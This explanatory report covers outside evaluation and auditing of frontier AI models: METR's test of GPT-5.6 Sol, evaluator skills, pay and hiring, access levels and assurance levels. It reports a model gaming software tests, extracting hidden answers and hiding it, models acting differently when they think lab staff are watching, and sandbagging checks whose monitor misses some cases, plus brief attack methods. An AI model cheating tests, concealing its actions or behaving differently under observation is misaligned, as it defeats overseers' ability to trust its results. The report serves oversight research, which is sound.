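# Technical capacity outside AI companies for evaluating and regulating AI systems

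## What does judging an AI system from outside its developer involve?

Outside evaluation, also called third-party evaluation, is the testing of an AI system by people who do not work for the company that built it. These evaluators include university researchers with ordinary customer accounts and government laboratories that receive new models before the public does. Most of the debate about them concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) limits the term to systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so an unchanged model can leave the category as newer models improve.

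Companies keep most frontier models on their own servers. Outsiders send in text and get text back, and the company decides whether they see anything more. Open-weight models are the exception, since anyone can download their parameters and run them.

### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

People in the field often use "evaluation," "red teaming" and "audit" interchangeably. Bogen (2025) argues in *Assessing AI* that this habit creates mismatched expectations about what testing will deliver. An evaluation is a structured test of what a system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards can stop it from doing. In red teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to draw out harmful outputs or find a weakness. An audit checks a system, or a company's claims and practices, against a stated standard, and may include evaluations.

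In the case of hacking, an evaluator might measure how many flaws a model can find in a set of test programs. A red team would try to talk the public version of the model into helping with an attack on a bank. An auditor would check whether the company tested for hacking ability when its own safety policy required it, and whether the safeguards it described exist.

The same term can refer to different kinds of evaluation. As Bogen points out, red teaming for unforeseen harms needs a broad mix of testers who are free to choose what they try, while red teaming of a particular safeguard needs specialists and perhaps a fixed protocol. A company that has done only the second kind has not searched for unforeseen harms, even if its report calls the work red teaming. The term "audit" is even less well defined. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that frontier auditing in their sense, with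 deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist, although they counted a few early approximations. In September, Krywko still found no standard for what a rigorous audit entails in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

### One evaluation, step by step

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, reported in June 2026 on its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship (METR, 2026). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK AI Security Institute published before it changed its name in February 2025, describes the stages of an evaluation more fully. Together they give a fair picture of the work and of where outsiders are at a disadvantage to employees.

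Testers start from a harm and work back to something they can measure. For an attack on a power grid, they have to decide which skills the attacker would need from the model and how skilled the attacker already is. The institute calls this risk modelling. Its early priorities included help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, effects on individuals and society, and systems that act without much human oversight. Company employees making the same choices can consult usage logs, incident reports and the behaviour of models still in training, while most outsiders have only what the company has published. Government testers can also draw on national security information about who might misuse a model and how.

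The evaluator then needs tasks to give the model. The cheapest are sets of questions, where a second language model grades the answers against a marking scheme written by experts. For agents, meaning models that act on a computer over many steps, the AI Security Institute often hides a piece of text (a "flag") on a target machine and counts a success if the agent finds it. Uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with the AI system and with existing tools such as internet search, are at the expensive end. The developer's employees have a large advantage in designing tasks because they have seen the model's internal test results, so they know roughly how hard a task must be to reveal anything. An outsider can spend months on tasks that turn out to be trivial or impossible for the model they receive. The institute tries to save time by designing its tests and drafting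 the form of its report before it receives the model.

Unlike an employee, an outside tester has to ask the developer for access to a model or wait for its release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were partnerships with the developer, and the three without company involvement all concerned models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. The version of the model also matters, because a released model refuses many dangerous requests, and a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell whether the model is capable of helping. OpenAI therefore gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the final checkpoint (the saved version of the model), as well as the raw text of the model's reasoning. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outsiders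 have only the same access as ordinary users.

Running the test is difficult, especially for outsiders. An agent needs scaffolding, which is software that supplies it with tools, prompts and ways to recover from errors, and poor scaffolding makes a strong model look weak. OpenAI sent METR a guide to setting up its coding agent, Codex. A tester inside the company can ask the people who built the system. Brundage and colleagues report that outsiders face tight limits on the number of queries, bugs that appear only after hours of testing, and providers that switch to a weaker version of the model under heavy load without telling anyone. Outsiders also have a fraction of the developer's computing budget. Companies often decline to promise not to train on the test questions, and such training could make the questions unreliable for later tests.

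Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a success, and METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on that decision. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited flaws in the test setup, extracted answers it was not meant to see and tried to hide what it had done. The horizon was 11.3 hours with the cheating attempts scored as failures and, according to eWeek (2026), over 270 hours with them scored as successes, which is beyond the range in which METR trusts its test. METR considered neither figure reliable. OpenAI's staff could look for the origin of the cheating in the model's training, but the access METR lists would not let METR do so.

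Test results are also hard to interpret. A model's failure at a task proves little, because it might have succeeded with better prompts or tools, so the worst behaviour that testers see is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. The model may also behave differently depending on who it thinks is testing it. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, in which researchers kept the tasks the same and varied who the model was told it was talking to. Answers to supposed AI lab employees tended to be more cautious. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer showed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person. To judge the actual risk a capability poses, testers also need to know what protections surround the model in use. This is difficult for outsiders because, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes, most third-party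 evaluations have given no access to developers' live internal systems.

The last step is the report. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post, which METR disclosed at the top. OpenAI needed nobody's approval for its own account, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), in which it rates the model under its own Preparedness Framework as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and below that threshold in AI self-improvement.

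### Who the outsiders are

METR and Apollo Research are probably the best-known specialists, and they are funded differently. METR is funded mainly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses gifts from frontier companies' employees, though it accepts a good deal of free model use. Apollo, which studies scheming (a model's covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend), left its nonprofit sponsor in January 2026 and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social mission. Apollo Research (2026) explained that a nonprofit would struggle to meet demand at scale. Apollo has raised money from investors and is building tools to monitor coding agents, which it plans to offer first to companies at the forefront of making or using such agents. A developer whose model Apollo tests could therefore also become a customer for those tools.

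Other assessors were commercial from the start, such as Irregular, which tests hacking ability, and Gray Swan, which tests safeguards. Large consultancies are also entering the field. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has set up an evaluation practice with Accenture.

Academics and independent researchers are numerous but lack protection when they test AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes thousands of people willing to do this work, far more than any company employs or hires for it. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a legal safe harbour for such testing. A year later, *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, proposed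 researcher protections and proper channels for reporting flaws. Civil society groups overlap with these researchers. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties organisation in Washington where Bogen works, studies how assessments should be designed, while SaferAI grades companies' published safety policies.

Some government bodies test AI models, and others regulate them. The AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models by arrangement with the developers, some of them before release. Regulators have legal powers. The main example for frontier models is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

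### How far to rely on developers' own tests

Developers have a reasonable case for doing much of the testing themselves. They know the system, can test it throughout training, and can change it the same day. Each outsider with deep access adds a way for a model or a dangerous finding to leak. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that longer outside access requires more oversight from the company and may delay a release. It also notes that a model can change so much in the last twenty working days before release that outsiders test something different from what the public gets. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and there are no technical standards to keep their methods consistent.

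Companies that evaluate their own AI systems have a conflict of interest. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) calls these self-evaluations often sophisticated and commendably open, but objects that the evaluator and the evaluated are the same entity. A safety team that finds a serious problem the week before launch has to ask its own employer to fall behind competitors. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on such teams to narrow their questions or sign off early, and cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a case where excessive self-certification let commercial pressure override safety.

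Company staff also share assumptions and lack expertise in some areas. The Frontier Model Forum itself accepts that outsiders may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas, where a developer may lack the data or knowledge. Secrecy makes both problems worse, because readers of a system card usually cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that companies "kind of write their own rules."

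Brundage now runs an institute that promotes independent audits, and several of his co-authors on *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that might carry them out, which is a reason to discount their enthusiasm somewhat. Their best evidence still holds, which is that the UK and US government institutes found safety problems before release that the developers then fixed. The developers' arguments are good reasons for companies to test a great deal, but they give the public no reason to accept the results unchecked.

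### What capacity consists of

An outsider doing this work needs skilled people, access to the system, data and computing power, time, independence and legal authority. A shortage of any one of these can waste the others. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that having a million documents gets an auditor no further than having none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

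Time also limits how deeply evaluators can test a system. The AI Security Institute planned its tests in tiers. Automated checks would take one to two weeks, including quality control and reporting, and a standard round with some manual work would take another week or two. Full expert red teaming and uplift studies could take several more weeks, and the institute planned to start them only if earlier results were worrying. According to *Expanding External Access*, evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new methods, build tailored scaffolding or even re-run failed tests. A short window therefore leaves no time for the deepest tests when early results show they are needed.

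Assessors can be more or less independent of the developer. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, set the audit's scope, and could sometimes veto unfavorable findings.

Authority determines what happens after an evaluation but, unlike the rest, adds nothing to what an outsider can find out. METR can publish a worrying result, and customers, journalists or the developer may respond, but METR cannot hold back a release. At the time of its early work, the AI Security Institute thought the science too young for its tests to certify any system as safe. Regulators tend to have the opposite problem from METR. They can order an evaluation but rarely have the expertise to design one or check the grading, as *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* observes. The AI Office has partly addressed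 this by paying METR for technical help in assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI systems.

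## What skills do evaluators and regulators need, and where do they find them?

For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) asked people who check AI systems for a living what skills the work requires. Their answers covered technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. The interviewees thought it unlikely that any one person has depth in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists. Groves and colleagues add that such a team works only if its members can explain their subjects to one another.

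### The skills, task by task

Machine-learning engineers get the model to perform at its best. They build the scaffolding, keep many test runs going at once and read the logs when runs fail. Poor scaffolding can greatly lower a score. Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent can break into a practice network, which takes about fifty commands, and the model would succeed 90% of the time with working software. The tester's software loses one command in fifty on average and gives the agent no way to retry, so a lost command ends the attempt. The chance that all fifty commands get through is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the measured success rate drops to about 33%. The tester could not identify the fault from the score alone, but an engineer who read the logs would see attempts ending in the same error and could probably fix it in an afternoon.

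More runs do not fix an evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Evaluators need statistical skill to avoid other mistakes, such as concluding from a few failures that a model cannot do a task. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, which is worrying if the task is a step towards making a pathogen.

Evaluators and regulators also need to judge whether a test measures the right thing. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. The audits calculate an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. Because the ratio compares only selection rates, a tool that chose applicants at random would score very well. One interviewee in *Going pro?* objected that the law takes no account of a tool's accuracy.

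The impact ratio comes from US civil rights law, so auditing a hiring tool properly requires someone who knows discrimination law and someone who can turn it into a calculation. Evaluations in other fields need different experts. A biologist can tell whether a model's laboratory advice would work or only sounds plausible, and a security specialist can tell whether a practice network resembles a real one.

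Auditing a company's practices takes skill in interviewing and investigation. Several people told Groves and colleagues that existing standards often check only whether a process exists. One auditor complained that a company could satisfy parts of ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, with very little effort or a great deal. To find out how much effort a company made, an auditor has to question the staff who did the work and compare their answers with the documents.

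Outsiders who see unreleased models or dangerous results must also keep them secure, or companies will have a good reason to refuse access next time. Regulators need lawyers too. The European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), the regulation on how the Commission tests general-purpose models and runs cases that may end in a fine, covers matters from the technical means of access to limitation periods. Lawyers can draft the rules on limitation periods by themselves, but they need engineers to help draft the rules on access.

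### What a regulator can buy

A regulator can reasonably hire outsiders for skills that are rare, expensive or only occasionally needed, such as a virologist for a two-month study or a team to build scaffolding for a single model. Besides the AI Office's contract with METR, the European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose fields include frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing. Panel members serve two-year terms, according to the Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out particular evaluations.

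The regulator's own staff should choose what to investigate, question companies under legal powers, hold confidential files, and decide whether the evidence shows a breach, because these tasks use the regulator's authority. They also need enough engineering and statistics to tell good technical work from bad. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, based on an interview with Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the UK AI Security Institute, similarly argues that governments can assess frontier AI effectively only if they build and keep deep technical skill internally.

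Judging a contractor probably takes at least two or three people who have run evaluations themselves. They would need the full transcripts, the test code, the number of attempts and the reasons for discarding any of them, and the contract has to require all of this before work starts. They should also rerun a sample of the tests. It also helps to have the contractor test a model whose abilities the regulator already knows, because a surprisingly low score would suggest a fault in the setup. In the network example, a regulator would have no reason to doubt the 33% figure on its own, but would very likely find the lost commands by reading twenty failed transcripts.

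### The AI Office's attempt to define a qualified evaluator

In the EU, companies often choose the external evaluators who test their models, so the AI Office has to judge whether those evaluators are good enough. The EU's Code of Practice, which explains how providers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act, gives external evaluators a role in assessing models that pose "systemic risk," broadly the most capable ones. On 15 July 2026, the AI Office held an online workshop with experts from 19 organisations and proposed a system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

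According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, evaluators should have expertise in the relevant domain, the skills to assess systemic risk, and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants responded positively overall but raised some concerns. They asked for clarification of the scoring system and suggested how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office replied in writing and described its answers as current views that may change as the field develops.

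Scoring independence would be contentious. A scorer would have to decide, for instance, whether METR's free use of companies' models counts as financial influence. The designers of any such system must also decide whether excellent qualifications can make up for weak independence. If the two scores are added together, a highly skilled evaluator with close ties to the provider could outrank a competent one with no ties.

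The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) asked applicants to an AI Office workshop for experience of high-quality evaluations, such as red teaming, uplift studies or white-box work (examining a model's internal activations or weights). Applicants could instead show a record of influential writing on evaluation. The workshop did not cover requirements for the scientific panel or for experts the Commission appoints itself.

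interface, a European technology policy think tank, wants the AI Office to run a clear accreditation scheme for evaluators. It also argued that the Code should require outside assessment by default, with an exemption only when a company has searched for four weeks and found nobody qualified. An exemption like that depends heavily on how the AI Office defines "qualified," because a demanding definition would let more companies go without an outside assessor.

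### Should individuals be certified?

Accreditation usually applies to organisations, while certification in this debate mostly means a credential for a person. *Going pro?*, a joint study by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and the Center for Democracy & Technology, is the most detailed account of what practitioners think of such credentials. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers held 15 semi-structured interviews with auditors, model evaluators, standards specialists and people who train or certify others. They asked about "AI assurance," which means measuring and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is, whether it is a hiring algorithm or a frontier model.

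Nearly all interviewees favoured some form of certification or accreditation. They thought it would help clients recognise competent people, give newcomers a way into the field and make companies more willing to commission assessments. Small firms might compete more easily if their staff held a credential. Two interviewees wanted regulators to be able to act against certified people who broke professional rules, which is much harder without a recognised profession to remove them from.

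The same people had serious doubts about whether certification would work. They had not agreed on what a certified person should be able to do, and clients may be unable to tell a demanding certificate from a meaningless one. Experienced evaluators have little reason to sit an exam, so a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner. Groves and colleagues also warn that someone with a general certificate might feel competent to approve a system for banking or medicine and miss risks specific to that field.

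For people who evaluate frontier models, the biggest problem is probably how fast the methods change. One interviewee described the practices for evaluating agents as "80% non-overlapping" with those for earlier generative models. Anyone certified on the earlier methods would have had to relearn most of the job within a few years. Groves and colleagues propose separate certification tracks for technical testing, risk management and law, with periodic renewal. They note that toxicologists recertify every five years, but people who test frontier models would need to do so much more often.

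The interviewees' support for certification is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample was small and included the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which train and certify auditors. When asked who should do the certifying, many interviewees suggested their own organisation. Their doubts are stronger evidence, because some of them had a commercial reason to play them down.

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three options: certifying individuals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting their firms. The government preferred to start with individuals. Certifying a process is expensive and slow, taking six months to a year on average in cybersecurity, and could give the false impression that there is agreement on methods. But the government also thought that setting up a regulated professional body immediately "may be premature."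 No organisation accredited by the UK's national accreditation service was issuing any of the existing certificates in AI assurance.

The government therefore backed a consortium chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, which launched in June 2026. In its first year the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, draw up a skills framework and work out what information assessors need from clients, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap takes its next step*. A certification scheme would come later, perhaps beginning with auditors. Until then, a client choosing a tester for a frontier model would do better to read candidates' published evaluations than to ask for a certificate.

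### Pay and hiring

People who can run these tests well can usually earn far more at an AI company. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a March 2026 brief by Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood from the America First Policy Institute, compares federal pay limits with industry pay. The institute is partisan, and the brief also blames diversity programmes for the government's hiring problems, but the pay limits come from official salary tables. The industry figure comes from Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their pay, normally including shares, so the comparison somewhat overstates the gap in cash pay.

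Job adverts give British pay figures. The AI Security Institute's pay scale appears in its own advert, *Research Engineer*, and in 2025 adverts copied on two job boards, JobLeads (*Research Engineer- Control Team*) and Jobijoba. *AI Security Research Engineer* (2026) gives the pay for a comparable job at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

| Post | Annual pay | Source |
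|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, level 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | Jobijoba |
| AI Security Institute, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | AI Security Institute |
| AI Security Institute, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | JobLeads |
| AI Security Institute, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | JobLeads |
| AI Security Institute, level 7 | £145,000 | JobLeads |
| Alan Turing Institute, AI security research engineer | £45,505–£51,241 | The Alan Turing Institute |
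| US federal maximum, General Schedule (most staff), 2025 | $195,200 | Salvador and colleagues |
| US federal maximum, Executive Schedule (few posts), 2025 | $250,600 | Salvador and colleagues |
| Median software engineer in the AI industry | over $500,000 | Salvador and colleagues |

The AI Security Institute pays these salaries by adding a "technical talent allowance" to ordinary civil service pay. At level 7 the allowance is £76,230, more than the base salary of £68,770. Even the institute's lowest listed level pays much more than the Turing post, so publicly funded bodies in the same city may be competing for staff with each other as well as with companies. US agencies can pay bonuses, but total pay normally cannot exceed the Executive Schedule maximum. The federal personnel office can lift that limit for posts it considers critical.

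Slow and rigid hiring makes the problem worse. Wallich told GovInsider that name-blind recruitment and standard interview panels, though well meant, can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent, and that rigid promotion rules frustrate new hires. Security clearance is another obstacle. The AI Security Institute tells applicants that the lower levels of vetting usually require at least two years of recent UK residence and the highest usually ten, though some jobs need no vetting. A leading researcher who has just moved to London may therefore be able to join the institute but not discuss classified work. The institute has piloted "Class Approvals," which speed up hiring while keeping the usual interview and oversight standards.

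The US government has tried hiring technical staff for short terms. Its Tech Force programme, announced in December 2025, places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in technical jobs at federal agencies for one or two years, and received over 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. Agencies can also take people on secondment from universities and nonprofits. The Pentagon can take them from private companies too, and Salvador and colleagues want to extend that power across the government. Short terms make lower pay easier to accept, but an evaluator may leave soon after learning how the agency's tests work.

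A training course that Wallich developed with a colleague at the AI Security Institute has reached over 400 civil servants. It teaches the basics of frontier AI, which should help officials ask specialists better questions but will not make them specialists. The Astra Fellowship, which Wallich now manages at the nonprofit Constellation Institute, aims to bring more researchers into AI safety.

### Hiring from AI companies

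Evaluators and regulators can most quickly find people who understand frontier models by hiring from the companies that build them. According to an AI Security Institute advert copied on Jobs Radar, the institute's team studying how AI influences people includes staff from frontier AI companies. These people know things no course teaches, such as which internal tests a developer is likely to have run and which of its published claims deserve a closer look.

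They may also have friends at the company, shares in it or hopes of going back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has an employment check that misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a company offering an evaluator a job at four times their salary while they are still evaluating it. The example is exaggerated, but the temptation is real, since a US official at the top of the General Schedule would get a rise of more than 150% by moving to the median industry pay in the table.

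The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, calls for deep technical expertise and meaningful independence. Its specific conditions for independence apply to organisations. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. An organisation could meet all of these conditions and still send an evaluator who left the company being evaluated a month earlier, although the letter does ask evaluators to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. The rules for the EU's scientific panel have a similar gap. Candidates may not work for or have a contract with a provider when they apply or during their term, but that condition does not cover earlier jobs.

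Stricter rules can make experts harder to recruit. US officials generally have to sell most of their shares in private technology companies, which Salvador and colleagues list among the reasons experts stay away from government. They suggest a part-time reserve whose members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private-sector jobs. That might suit an agency that wants help adopting AI, but a regulator could not reasonably let reservists test their own employer's model.

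A ban on hiring from AI companies would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models. Barring former employees from testing their old company's models for a few years would exclude much less expertise, because someone who has left OpenAI could still test a model from Google. Evaluators should also have to report any job offer from a company they are testing, and step aside from the testing if they want to consider it. These rules are harder to follow in a small team, which may have only one person who can do the work.

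## How much access to a model does an evaluation need?

The access an evaluator needs depends on the conclusion they want to reach. An outsider with an ordinary account can prove that a model can write working attack code by getting it to write some. Showing that a model can't do this is much harder, because failed attempts prove little. To conclude that a company handles its model safely, the evaluator needs documents as well as access to the model.

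In *Expanding External Access*, Jacob Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time to test it. They think plenty of one can only partly make up for a lack of another. For example, an evaluator who had a company's entire training dataset but could only send the model prompts would still struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour).

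### Black-box access

An evaluator with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs. This is enough to run question sets, give an agent tasks and look for prompts that get past the safeguards. If the company provides the model before release, as OpenAI says it has done since GPT-4, evaluators may find dangerous abilities in time for the company to act before the public can use the model.

A model's refusals can leave large gaps in an evaluation's results. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reported that Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two biology tests. Both scored well on the questions they answered, but those may have been the less dangerous ones. A developer can avoid this problem by supplying a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse, and switching off the filters that block dangerous inputs and outputs.

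Some evaluators also receive the text of the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning exposed many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later coding model, METR examined 81 transcripts. Staff read 30 of them, and a monitoring model checked the other 51. The monitor flagged seven for possible sandbagging, but all were false alarms. It had caught 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test, so it could well miss a real one.

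Charnock and colleagues classify reasoning text as black-box access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, classifies raw reasoning text as grey-box. One company's "grey-box access" may therefore include no more than what another company calls black-box.

The best-known criticism of black-box testing is a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, "Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits." As Hurel and colleagues summarise it, testers can try only a limited number of inputs, their biases affect which ones they choose, and explanations based only on outputs may get the causes of a model's behaviour wrong. Some evaluators have since gained access to reasoning text and been given more time, which helps, but they can still try only a tiny fraction of possible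 inputs.

Black-box access carries some risk for the developer. Someone could collect a model's answers and train a copy on them, a technique called distillation. A dishonest evaluator could also use a helpful-only version to plan a cyberattack.

### Grey-box access

Grey-box access adds some intermediate information and limited control over the model. The evaluator may see how the safety filters responded to a prompt, or log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They may also be able to change how the model selects tokens, or train it further on examples they choose (fine-tuning).

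Log-probabilities help most with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing that answer, since 0.9999^1000 is about 0.905. If the developer's interface reports probabilities for text the evaluator supplies, the evaluator can enter the dangerous answer and multiply its token probabilities to find how likely it is, without waiting for it to appear. But the result covers only that exact wording, so the evaluator still has to think of other ways the model might phrase the answer.

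Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has hidden. An evaluator might train the model on examples of full answers to questions it normally refuses, then test whether it has the relevant knowledge. If the examples teach the model the skill being tested, the result will overstate the danger. Fine-tuning is especially relevant for models that customers can fine-tune, because it shows what those customers could do.

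These tools also reveal more to a dishonest evaluator. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2024 attack by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that used log-probabilities to infer details of a model's architecture. A model computes its scores for the next token by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix. The scores can vary in only as many independent ways as the list has entries, so an attacker who collects enough scores can calculate the list's length, which companies often keep secret. The filters' responses are also sensitive, because they would help an attacker find the prompts that come closest to getting through.

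### White-box access

An evaluator with white-box access can examine and change the model's internal workings. Gradients show how a small change in the input or in an internal value would affect the output. The evaluator can use them to search for an input that defeats the safeguards, while an evaluator with black-box access must rely more on trial and error. Activations are the values that the model computes as it processes a prompt. The evaluator can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise activations that accompany deception in known cases and then look for similar ones elsewhere. But the probe may have learned to recognise something that merely tends to occur alongside deception, such as a certain type of prompt.

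In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its benefits came from open-weight models. Similar methods would probably work on closed models, but outsiders had not yet shown how well they work under a company's security rules and deadlines.

White-box access also carries the greatest risk for the developer. An evaluator who can query activations and gradients freely may be able to reconstruct some of the model's parameters, and anyone who obtains the full weights can run the model without its filters. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting evaluators work through a controlled interface or on site.

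### Training information and documents

Charnock and colleagues divide the information an evaluator might need into four types: training data, the settings in which people use the model, the company's internal evaluations, and its safeguards. The settings include scaffolding. An evaluator who does not know which scaffolding customers use may test a weaker system than the one customers get.

Companies can give evaluators more or less detailed information. When METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it sent OpenAI a list of questions. OpenAI replied that it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's core results, and that it had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true. It would probably have needed training records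 to check the first statement and OpenAI's full internal test reports to check the second.

Full reports and transcripts would also show whether a company had reported only its best results. But they can contain dangerous details about pathogens or about weaknesses in the safeguards, and information about training data could help a competitor build a similar model. Charnock and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details that evaluators do not need and giving the riskiest documents only to evaluators with strong security.

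### What counts as "appropriate" access in the EU?

Providers that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code refers to three standards: "best practice," "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose a level of access for each.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
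| Model | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and reasoning text | Adds fine-tuning, log-probabilities and filter responses | Adds activations, gradients and direct access to filters |
| Information | Outline of training topics, instructions given to the model, details of safeguards | Adds tool settings and evaluation methods | Adds contents of training data and full internal test reports |
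| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Release decisions that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues regard Level 1 as the minimum under the Code. One reason they give is that, for monitoring after release, the Code requires companies to give outside evaluators the model's reasoning text and the versions with the fewest safeguards. They argue that sharing these before release would create similar risks and costs, so companies should probably do that too. They acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation, and that meeting the "best practice" or "state of the art" standard may not be enough to comply.

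The access levels are also inconsistent about time. Level 1 evaluators are described as having too little time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, yet Level 1 gives them at least 20 working days. The "best practice" standard refers to practices that providers already accept, so it stays low if they all give little access.

Charnock and colleagues think Level 2 is clearly feasible. OpenAI has previously offered fine-tuning and log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK and US government institutes several versions of their safety filters along with technical details. But no company appeared to have told evaluators more about its training data than Level 1 requires.

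### What an audit can assure

The access levels describe what an evaluator receives. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions about a company and its models. They give cost estimates with "very high uncertainty."

| Assurance level | Duration and cost | What auditors can find | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
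| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Several months; about $1 million or more | Careless safety work; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas they did not sample; long-running concealment |
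| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

At Level 1, auditors accept most of what the company tells them. At Level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests, interview staff, and check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Level 3 adds white-box access to all of the company's models and detailed records of its computing use. If the company used more computing than its declared projects needed, auditors would know to look for an undisclosed model. Level 4 adds hardware checks and unannounced inspections, and might suit an agreement between the US and China, where neither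 side would trust the other to comply.

Even complete access to one model would not assure the public that a company is safe. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may have other models, including internal tools with broader permissions than its public product. The company can also add a tool or change a filter after the audit, which may change the risk even if the model stays the same.

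Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for frontier AI in general and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first Level 1 audits. METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol also seems closest to Level 1, since METR used an ordinary programming interface and relied on OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. Brundage and colleagues thought Level 2 could be ready by mid-2026. They thought Level 3 might be ready by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

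### Models that recognise a test

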